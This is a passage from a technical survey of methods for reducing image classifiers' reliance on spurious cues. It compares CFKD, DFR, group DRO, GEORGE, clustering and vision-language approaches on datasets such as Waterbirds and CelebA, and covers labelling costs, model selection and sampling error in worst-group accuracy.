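| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods generally do better than DFR and group DRO, and that CFKD is the most consistent. Their conclusion holds for average group accuracy, where CFKD comes first on six of the nine datasets. On worst-group accuracy, CFKD comes first on only four and leads RR-ClArC by a mean of three points, while group DRO does about as well as P-ClArC. No method is dependable for the worst group, since each has a worst-group accuracy below 50% on at least one dataset.

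### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, DFR and group DRO all had a correct group label for every image in that comparison. Delzer and Bender then repeated it with labels from *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which looks for groups in a classifier's heatmaps. Images on which the classifier relies on the watermark should have similar heatmaps, and so should images on which it relies on the mouth. SpRAy computes a similarity for each pair of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$,

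$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and uses these similarities to place the images in a space where similar heatmaps lie close together. Clustering programs almost never separated the groups well, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and drew the cluster boundaries by hand.

They obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets, and the labels for Squares were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in one of the minority groups, but only six belonged there, and it missed the group's other four members. It never found gender in CelebA Blond, where the clusters often followed the colour of the background. In Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images. The background colour and the black bar could be real spurious cues that the study's group labels don't cover.

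The table gives the results with SpRAy's labels, again as average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy. CFKD uses no group labels, so its figures are the same as before.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
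| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Across these five datasets, mean worst-group accuracy drops by 11 points for P-ClArC, nine for RR-ClArC, five for DFR and between two and three for group DRO.

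The Squares rows also show how noisy the comparison is. SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images in the symmetric version and seven in the asymmetric one, so the two sets of results should be nearly identical. But RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.2% on symmetric Squares, and P-ClArC's fell from 63.0% to 32.2% on the asymmetric version. A 20-point gap between two methods on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

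### Why DFR and group DRO do poorly

DFR had only 32 images on most datasets, eight from each group. These images came from the training set, because holding images out would have left even fewer for training the original network. In most cases, the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and fine-tuning barely changed the last layer.

The results roughly fit this explanation. On symmetric Smiling and Follicles, the network had not memorized its training images, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 27 and 23 points. On the other seven datasets the average gain was 10 points, although it was 38 on asymmetric Squares.

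Delzer and Bender acknowledge that using training images probably held DFR back. They also fine-tuned the existing layer without a penalty, so it started from a solution that already fitted the images. Kirichenko and colleagues' original version fits a new layer from scratch with a penalty and averages ten fits. It might have done better, although memorization would still have distorted the features it used. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks had usually been pretrained on ImageNet, while Delzer and Bender's had seen only 800 images (about 1,200 for Follicles).

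Group DRO had the same problem because it also started from the trained network, and its group weights have little effect once the loss is near zero. Strong weight decay can gradually undo the fit, which may be why group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data and sometimes over a thousand. Even with that much training, eight images show little of the variety among blond men.

### Choosing a model with two images

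A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. The uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 scored 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set.

A wide search over settings makes this worse. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to compute the CAV, two types of CAV and three ways of summarizing the features, for 156 combinations in all. Suppose every combination produced a bad model, with a true accuracy of 30% on the minority groups, and the models made independent errors. In the asymmetric version, about 14 of them would still classify both minority validation images correctly. In the symmetric version, about one would classify all four correctly, while a good model with a true accuracy of 85% would do so only 52% of the time.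 Real errors aren't independent, since every model is tested on the same few images, but the selected model can easily have scored well by chance.

Choosing models by their validation results repeatedly missed better ones. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC's test accuracy was highest when the projection came after the sixth layer, but the first layer did best on the validation images. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model had an average group accuracy of 76.6%, and changing only the type of CAV would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC has even more settings, including a penalty strength that ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of its top 20 models by validation accuracy would have matched the result with true labels, but the selected model scored 57.0%. DFR and group DRO have few settings, which limits how much accuracy a poor choice can lose.

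CFKD avoids the two-image problem by using *feedback accuracy*, which draws on all the validation images, not just the rare ones. It is the share of their counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy rose with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy did not. But measuring it requires generating new counterfactuals for each model and having the teacher judge them.

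### What CFKD costs

With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, someone has to make 4,000 judgments. Xuan and colleagues' workers took 4.5 seconds to judge a heatmap, and at that speed one person would need five hours. Labelling the background of all 1,000 images would take under an hour and a half at the 4.9 seconds they measured per image. CFKD needs no group labels, but it may take more human work than labelling every image. With so few images, group labels are quick to collect. The shortage is of minority images, which CFKD addresses by making more of them.

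A teacher may need to judge fewer counterfactuals. In 2023, Bender and colleagues had a human teacher judge three rounds of 100 counterfactuals of follicle images, and the later counterfactuals changed the cells instead of the follicle's size. But they had no unbiased test set to measure the improvement on.

In the 2026 study, the verdicts came from a second network instead of a person. This teacher, called an *oracle*, was trained on a version of the dataset with groups of equal size. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this is unsuitable in practice, because a developer who had such a dataset should train on it directly. CFKD's results therefore depend on information from balanced data that the other methods did not have. Some of its gain may also have little to do with the spurious attribute. In 2025, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved accuracy even when the data had no spurious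 correlation, which they attribute to other knowledge from the teacher.

On a version of Squares with a weaker correlation, a human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did, and random verdicts reduced its accuracy to chance. This shows that the accuracy of the verdicts matters, but judging the brightness of a square is much easier than judging whether an altered tissue sample still contains cancer.

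The results depend just as much on the program that makes the counterfactuals. The 2025 paper compares four such programs on the symmetric datasets, using average group accuracy.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | SCE (used in CFKD) | FastDiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 55.3% |

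Only SCE, which Bender helped develop, worked on all three. It smooths the classifier's gradients, limits each counterfactual to one feature, and stops later counterfactuals from changing the same feature.

Despite its title, the 2026 study is not an independent test of CFKD. Bender led the method's development, and both authors worked on the 2025 paper. The 2026 study reports the same average group accuracies for CFKD on all five of the 2025 paper's datasets. DFR's reported accuracy, however, rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2, and fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on symmetric Camelyon17.

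CFKD's one clear failure was on asymmetric Camelyon17, where it left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO reached 75.6%. Delzer and Bender found nothing obviously wrong with the counterfactuals, but without a pathologist they couldn't tell whether the images were realistic or whether the oracle had classified them correctly.

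## Finding groups with no human group labels

Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs no group labels, but a teacher still has to judge thousands of generated images. Other methods look for the groups using only the images, their class labels and sometimes a model trained on other data. Some come close to group DRO's worst-group accuracy, but several still use group labels to choose settings or when to stop training. Each also needs an assumption about what spurious attributes look like, because the data alone can't identify them.

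### Why the data can't settle the question

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which two features each predict a yes-or-no class. The dataset mixes equal numbers of examples from two sources, with no record of which example came from which. Overall, $X_1$ matches the class 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two explanations fit:

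- $X_1$ is the core feature and matches the class 75% of the time in both sources. $X_2$ is spurious, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- $X_2$ is the core feature and matches the class 85% of the time in both sources. $X_1$ is spurious, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Each combination of features and class is as common under one explanation as under the other. For instance, both features match the class in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of examples under either explanation. More data wouldn't distinguish the explanations, but recording each example's source would, because only the spurious feature's reliability differs between sources. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises in any dataset where the spurious features are related to the class.

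They also tested this on two-coloured digits, where the core feature is shape in the usual version and colour in a swapped version. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the class only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses the true sources | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
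| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimization favours features that have the same relation to the class in every source. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) first guesses the sources, then does something similar. Its guess relies on an ERM network depending mainly on the spurious feature. ERM depends mainly on colour in both versions, so EIIL discards colour in both, which is a mistake in the swapped version.

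What counts as spurious also depends on what the class is supposed to mean. In early user studies for *Salient ImageNet* (2021), online workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog is still recognizable without them. When core features were defined as those that are always part of the object, limbs became core. The strength of a feature's correlation with the class doesn't determine whether it is spurious either. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that some features of appearance and setting were more informative about a film's genre than several core features.

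### GEORGE: clustering the network's features

GEORGE, from Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, relies on hidden groups forming clusters in a network's features:

1. Train a network with ERM and record the features of every image.
2. Compress the features to a few dimensions and cluster each class separately.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
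4. Keep the saved version with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

A program chooses the number of clusters using the *silhouette score*, the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all images, where $a$ is an image's mean distance from the other images in its cluster and $b$ is its mean distance from the nearest other cluster. The program then splits the clusters further, because standard clustering often missed small groups.

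A network's prediction depends only on its features, so if the network does much worse on one group, that group's features must differ from the others', though the difference may not be large enough to form a clean cluster.

On the five-class coloured digits, GEORGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.4%, according to Garg and colleagues, compared with zero for ERM and 78.5% for group DRO. ERM's average accuracy on these test images was 20.1%, about what guessing among five classes would give. The network had therefore learned almost nothing but colour, and its features separate the colours easily. On CelebA, GEORGE reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO. Faces differ in pose, age and lighting as well as gender, and being a woman is only a weak clue to blond hair, so the network's features are less likely to separate blond men from blond women.

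The next table shows how well the best-matching cluster fits each minority group. *BiT* is a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images.

| Group | Features | Share of the cluster in the group | Share of the group in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | ERM | 19% | 91% |
| Landbird on water | ERM | 33% | 93% |
| Blond man | ERM | 14% | 88% |
| Blond man | BiT | 93% | 68% |

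With ERM features, the cluster would contain about 1,220 blond men and 7,500 blond women. If training gave this cluster and the remaining blond faces equal weight, men's share of the blond class would rise only from 5.7% to 7.5%. With BiT features it would rise to 47%, which helps explain why GEORGE reached 87.3% with them. The larger network's pretraining supplied the missing knowledge on CelebA, but ERM features worked better on the other datasets, and a developer without group labels wouldn't know which to use.

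GEORGE chooses its stopping point without group labels, but it reuses training settings that were tuned with them. Its clusters can also reveal groups that nobody had thought to label. On skin-lesion images, 70% of runs produced a cluster of benign images in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier did worse on the biopsied lesions, which were the harder cases.

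*ExMap* clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction instead of the model's features. With last-layer retraining, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for the clusters, because LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% by balancing only the classes when they retrained on the validation images, whose backgrounds are already balanced within each class. The same baseline reached 73.7% on CelebA, so the clusters probably helped there. *ExMap* took its settings from the papers that introduced the methods it builds on, and those papers had used validation group labels.

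### Blurring the images

Just Train Twice has to catch its first network's mistakes early. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, works with a fully trained network instead, blurring each image and flagging those for which the prediction changes:

$$s_i = \mathbf 1\big[\arg\max f(T(x_i)) \ne \arg\max f(x_i)\big],$$

where $f$ is the trained network and $T$ is the blur. Kumar reasons that the network classifies most images by a shared rule but memorizes the exceptions, and that a small change to the image disrupts a memorized answer more easily.

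Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network, sampling the four pseudo-groups equally often.

| Group | Flagged | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, pseudo-groups | Accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
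| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, a gain more than four fifths as large as the one from true group labels. Only 37% of the flagged images are from minority groups. The landbird figures suggest that wrongly flagging majority images does real harm, although Kumar argues that it does little. Two thirds of the flagged landbirds are on land, so the rebalancing barely weakens the link between water and waterbirds. The flag rates imply that the log-odds against a waterbird on land fall from 4.13 to 1.13, but those against a landbird on water fall only from 1.75 to 1.43. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land and by 3.2 points for landbirds on water.

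Memorization may not fully explain why the blur changes the network's answer mainly on minority images. The blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours, so it may hide the bird while leaving the forest or lake recognizable. A network that can no longer detect the bird would then classify by background, which would change its answer mainly on minority images. Kumar's preliminary finding that the signal is weaker earlier in training fits both explanations, because a network that already misclassifies a waterbird on land has no correct answer for the blur to change. If the blur works by hiding the bird, it could fail when the spurious cue is a small detail, such as the metal token on an X-ray.

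The detection step uses no group labels and has no stopping point to tune. Kumar tested only one blur size, about a tenth of the image's width. The results come from a single run on one dataset, and Kumar did not compare the method with other ways of inferring groups.

### Sorting images into easy and hard

Garg and colleagues return to using mistakes, but build the inferred groups into the classifier, which they call a *neural classification tree*. They train a network on the classes, then mark each training image as easy if the prediction was right and hard if it was wrong. Two classes give four labels, such as "hard waterbird", which the network then learns to predict. Another round can split these labels further. A new image receives the class of its highest-scoring label, so the output also indicates its likely group.

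To show why mistakes should reveal minority images, they suppose that the background matches the class in a share $\rho$ of images and that the network's predictions follow the background except in a small share $\epsilon$. The minority groups' share of the mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho = 0.95$, this share is 72% at $\epsilon = 0.02$ but only 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The actual share in Just Train Twice's error set on Waterbirds was about 46%. Qiu and colleagues found that methods of this kind identify the minority group well on synthetic data where the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core one.

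On Waterbirds, the hard labels captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, they captured 73% of blond men, along with about a quarter of blond women. If those rates hold for the training images, only about 15% of the "hard blond" images show men, hardly more than in GEORGE's cluster. The tree's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Purer groups therefore can't explain its lead over GEORGE on CelebA. Sampling the hard blond faces more often may just make the network more likely to predict "blond", as seems to happen in Just Train Twice. The tree's average accuracy of 88.4% is almost the same as that method's 88.0%.

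Garg and colleagues chose the settings without group labels. They group the validation images by the label the network predicts at the first split, and use the lowest accuracy among these groups as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. The tree stops growing when this accuracy falls more than $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ below its best value $p$, where $n$ is the number of images in the worst group. They report that the substitute tracks true worst-group accuracy closely, but warn that it can fall too soon and stop the tree early.

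### Using vision-language models

A model trained on captioned images brings in knowledge from outside the dataset. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use one to list possible attributes. A captioning model describes each image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives. For each class $c$ and word $a$, they then compare the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the word:

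$$\gamma(a,c) = \tanh\left|\ln\frac{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ without } a}\right|$$

If accuracy on waterbirds were 70% when the caption mentions a forest and 95% otherwise, "forest" would score 0.30. On Waterbirds, the highest-scoring words included "pond" and "beach" for landbirds and "forest" and "tree" for waterbirds, along with stray words such as "frisbee". Zheng and colleagues cluster the images by these scores and train the network to jointly predict each image's class and cluster, with balanced sampling.

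Worst-group accuracy was 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on CelebA when the stopping point was chosen without group labels, using the average accuracy over sets of validation images that share a word. Choosing it with true group labels raised these figures to 88.1% and 87.4%. The number of clusters was fixed at three, a choice supported by worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, which require group labels to compute.

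The vocabulary comes from the captioning model's training, and the classifier's behaviour determines which words matter. Zheng and colleagues found that the words alone did not help. But the score doesn't separate spurious attributes from core features that are visible in only some images. A high score for "beak" might just mean that birds are easier to classify when the beak is visible.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, use the class names to indicate which feature is core. They start from CLIP's image features and its vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", which form the rows of a matrix $Z$. The projection

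$$\Pi = I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$$

removes whatever lies along those vectors. A linear classifier fitted to the remaining features has less information about the bird and depends more on the background. Its mistakes on Waterbirds capture 80% of the worst group, and 44% of the images it gets wrong belong there, compared with 79% and 24% for Just Train Twice.

A new linear classifier then learns to predict the pseudo-groups. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each group's share of the data to that group's score. For a group with 1% of the images, this is −4.6, so the classifier must learn a higher score to compensate. After training, the method drops the added term, so small groups keep their higher scores. It then sums the weights of the groups within each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two sizes of CLIP.

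| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names, no training | 54.2% | 55.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Linear classifier, ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |

Pretraining alone does not solve the problem, since the larger CLIP model misclassifies nearly three quarters of its worst group on both datasets. The class names matter more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. With the smaller model, leaving out the projection lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0% on CelebA and from 84.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail where CLIP lacks the relevant knowledge, as with a specific illness on X-rays.

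Although the method trains without group labels, Zhu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training. They also tried five strengths for the added term, but fixing the strength at 1 lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Only one of their datasets, photographs of six actions in unusual places, had no validation set, so they used the network from the end of training. With the smaller CLIP model, it scored 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for ERM and 74.4% for CLIP without further training. With the larger model, it scored 91.5%, compared with 89.0% for ERM and 81.7% for CLIP without further training. The method beat the better alternative by about 2.5 points with either model.

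A developer who suspects a particular cue could ask a multimodal model to label it in every image. The closest recent test, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), covers class labels rather than cues. It found that human annotators confirmed or incorporated a model's predictions in about half of difficult cases. Telling a forest from a lake should be much easier. Zheng and colleagues' results are a poor guide to current models because their captioning model was built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even so, a general description may still omit the cue. *ConceptScope* (2025) found that generated captions were accurate overall but often too general to capture the attribute of interest.

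### Choosing a model without group labels

Average validation accuracy is a poor guide for two reasons, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*. The validation set usually has the same correlation as the training set, so it rewards a classifier for using the background. Average accuracy can also dip for a while as the network stops relying on the background, so early stopping may end training just before the network improves. They measure the damage with a *price of unawareness*:

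$$\frac{\text{best worst-group accuracy among all the settings tried}}{\text{worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best average accuracy}}$$

On Waterbirds, the Just Train Twice model selected by average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, no better than ERM. Another setting would have reached about 60%, which is 1.36 times as high. For Learning from Failure on CelebA, the model selected the same way had a worst-group accuracy of 40.0%, and another setting would have reached about 67%, or 1.68 times as high.

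Their own method, TAB, has no settings of its own. It records every training image's loss throughout training, splits each class into two clusters by these histories, and repeats images from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. They chose the learning rate, penalty and final stopping point by average validation accuracy, which they reweighted on Waterbirds so that the balanced validation set would not bring in group information. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 55.9% on Waterbirds and from 34.8% to 40.0% on CelebA. Group DRO, with settings also chosen by average accuracy, reached 68.5% and 85.7%. TAB closed about half of the gap to group DRO on Waterbirds and a tenth on CelebA. These figures come from a smaller network than most papers use, and the CelebA figures from only 15% of its training images. However, few other tests exclude group labels so thoroughly.

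A method can also depend on group information through a single threshold. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes a way to repair a trained network by suppressing suspicious directions in its features. A direction is suspicious if a small corrective step strengthens it when the network has missed a class and weakens it when the network has wrongly predicted that class. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA without retraining. However, the threshold score for calling a direction suspicious came from comparisons with the known spurious cues.

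Inferred groups can replace true ones in validation. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) applies clusters found in the training set to the validation set and reports that this works well. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) also selects models using inferred groups and finds that many rival methods do worse than ERM on CelebA without group labels for validation. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses EIIL to divide the validation images into groups and argues that these can be imprecise as long as their mixtures differ substantially.

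Sohoni and colleagues measured how much this substitution lowers accuracy. On Waterbirds, GEORGE scored 76.2% when they chose the stopping point by its clusters and 83.8% when they used the true groups. Using the clusters also overestimated worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, GEORGE's accuracy was 70.8% on its worst cluster but 53.7% on the true worst group. Model selection only requires ranking models correctly, and the clusters still correctly ranked GEORGE above ERM.

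Validation on inferred groups can rank classifiers wrongly if the assumption behind the groups is wrong. In Lin and colleagues' swapped digits, colour is the core feature. A method that treats whatever ERM learned as spurious would separate the images whose colour matches the class from those whose colour doesn't. A classifier that correctly used colour would score zero on the mismatched images, while one that used shape would score about 75% on both sets. Selecting by worst-group accuracy would therefore favour the classifier that used shape.

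## What each label buys: the methods compared

The table compares the methods by what a person must supply, what that person must know beforehand and how much computing the method adds. It covers the main methods that Yang and colleagues compared with Concept DRO, as well as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which they left out. Running times are multiples of ERM's. Those for GEORGE, Concept DRO and DFR are simple counts of full training runs.

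| Method | A person supplies | Items, Waterbirds | Items, CelebA | The person must know | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | nothing | 0 | 0 | nothing | about 2 |
| Concept DRO | outside pictures | 100 | 100 | the cue and how it looks in the dataset | about 2 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), 5% | some validation group labels | 60 | 993 | the cue | 4.9 (Waterbirds), 1.5 (CelebA) |
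| Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) | validation group labels | 1,199 | 19,867 | the cue | 1.06 |
| DFR | validation group labels | 1,199 | 19,867 | the cue | about 1 |
| Just Train Twice | validation group labels | 1,199 | 19,867 | the cue | 1.9 to 3 |
| Group DRO | training and validation group labels | 5,994 | 182,637 | the cue | about 1 |

Xuan and colleagues measured 4.9 seconds to label each background. At that rate, 60 labels take five minutes and all 5,994 in Waterbirds take just over eight hours. Using SSA to avoid labelling them all adds nine hours of computing. The time savings are much larger on CelebA. If labelling gender takes as long per image, 993 labels take about 80 minutes, 19,867 take 27 hours, and 182,637 take about 250 hours, or six working weeks.

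These running times leave out the search for good settings. Joshi and colleagues found that this search takes about 100 times as much computation for methods that infer groups, such as Just Train Twice, because each combination of settings means inferring the groups again and retraining. They suggest checking the inferred groups directly against the labelled validation images, since the accuracy of those groups correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy.

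### The share of the gap each method closes

One way to compare the gains is to set ERM at 0% and group DRO at 100%. If $\text{WGA}$ is worst-group accuracy, the share of the gap that method $m$ closes is

$$\frac{\text{WGA}_m - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{WGA}_{\text{Group DRO}} - \text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}.$$

Yang and colleagues report a gap of 27.3 points on Waterbirds (62.6% to 89.9%) and 41.2 points on CelebA (47.7% to 88.9%). The last two columns show the loss in average accuracy compared with ERM.

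| Method | Gap closed, Waterbirds | Gap closed, CelebA | Average lost, Waterbirds | Average lost, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 50% | 17% | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Just Train Twice | 78% | 82% | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| AFR, 5% of validation labels | 88% | 72% | not reported | not reported |
| AFR, all validation labels | 102% | 83% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| SSA, 5% of validation labels | 90% | 95% | 4.7 | 2.1 |
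| SSA, all validation labels | 97% | 102% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 95% | 100% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Concept DRO | 96% | 98% | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Group DRO | 100% | 100% | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The first few group labels raise worst-group accuracy far more than later ones. On Waterbirds, SSA with 60 labels scores 24.5 points above ERM, or 0.4 points per label. The other 1,139 validation labels add 1.9 points, and labelling the 4,795 training images for group DRO adds another 0.9. On CelebA, the first 993 labels add 39.0 points and the next 18,874 add 3.1. Group DRO uses 162,770 more labels and scores 0.9 points lower than SSA with all the validation labels.

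More group labels don't guarantee a larger gain. Just Train Twice uses 20 times as many group labels as the 5% version of SSA, but it closes less of the gap on both datasets.

### What happens to average accuracy

Concept DRO nearly matches group DRO on blond men, the worst group in CelebA, but it loses four times as much average accuracy. On 162,770 photographs like those in the training set, concept DRO would classify about 560 more blond men correctly than ERM but make about 6,700 more mistakes overall, or 12 for each additional blond man classified correctly. Group DRO would classify about 570 more blond men correctly than ERM and make about 1,600 more mistakes overall.

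The loss also depends on how common the minority groups are after deployment. In Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds, ERM is right on 98.6% of images with the usual background and 73.1% of the rest. If Group DRO's accuracy on both minority groups equals its worst-group accuracy, it would be right on about 93.6% and 91.4%. Under that assumption, ERM is more accurate overall unless the minority groups make up more than about a fifth of the images, four times their share of the training set.

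*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) reweights the average to the training mix, but not every paper does. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes figures from *Change is Hard* that are almost certainly unweighted averages over the balanced test set. In these figures, ERM averages 84.1% on Waterbirds and group DRO 88.8%, so there seems to be no trade-off.

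### How strong the baseline is

Yang and colleagues compiled most of their comparison from existing results. Their ERM and Just Train Twice figures for Waterbirds and CelebA match those in Jo and colleagues and in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, including the standard deviations. Papers published up to 2026 therefore seem to share one set of old runs. The SSA and AFR figures are those published by the methods' developers.

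Other research groups trained the baselines themselves and found much smaller gaps. All the rows below use a ResNet-50.

| Source | ERM, Waterbirds | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Gap | ERM, CelebA | Group DRO, CelebA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 | 47.8% | 88.9% | 41.1 |
| *Change is Hard* | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 | 62.6% | 89.0% | 26.4 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 85.7% | 5.6 | 78.7% | 89.4% | 10.7 |
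| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 | 79.7% | 86.9% | 7.2 |

Most of the difference on Waterbirds comes from ERM, which improves by 22 points from the first row to the last. The percentage of the gap that a method closes loses its meaning when the gap is small. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, Just Train Twice closes 54% of the gap on Waterbirds and 26% on CelebA, while DFR closes 188% on Waterbirds and 97% on CelebA.

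Longer training and stronger augmentation (random cropping and flipping) can raise the baseline without any group labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compares the worst-group accuracy of a standard ERM network with that of an ERM network trained this way. The accuracies are 69.1% and 77.9% on Waterbirds, 57.6% and 66.5% on CelebA, and 41.7% and 75.6% on the CheXpert chest X-rays. The paper's ensemble method added only 1.2 points to the stronger baseline on CheXpert.

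### Differences that sampling error can explain

The worst group in Waterbirds is usually waterbirds on land, with 642 test images. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{642}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}.$$

For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, it is 2.2 points. The next table compares Concept DRO with four other methods, with 95% margins for the difference between two classifiers with independent errors.

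| Concept DRO compared with | Waterbirds difference | Margin | CelebA difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | −1.1 points (7 images) | ±3.4 | −0.9 points (2 images) | ±6.6 |
| SSA, 5% of labels | +1.7 (11 images) | ±3.6 | +1.3 (2 images) | ±6.9 |
| Just Train Twice | +5.0 (32 images) | ±3.8 | +6.5 (12 images) | ±7.4 |
| GEORGE | +12.6 (81 images) | ±4.1 | +33.1 (60 images) | ±8.7 |

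Only the lead over GEORGE is clear on both datasets. There isn't enough evidence to rank Concept DRO, SSA and group DRO against each other, but all three score far above their shared ERM baseline.

These margins are somewhat too wide for comparing methods, because every method is tested on the same images and the errors partly cancel. Suppose one classifier is right and the other wrong on 40 of the 642 images. The margin on the difference between them is then about 1.9 points, still more than the difference between Concept DRO and SSA. Researchers would have to publish their predictions for each image before anyone could calculate the actual margin.

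The standard deviations in results tables measure only how much accuracy varies between training runs. Concept DRO scores 88.8 ± 0.2% on Waterbirds, but every run is tested on the same 642 photographs, and a different 642 could easily change the result by a point or two.

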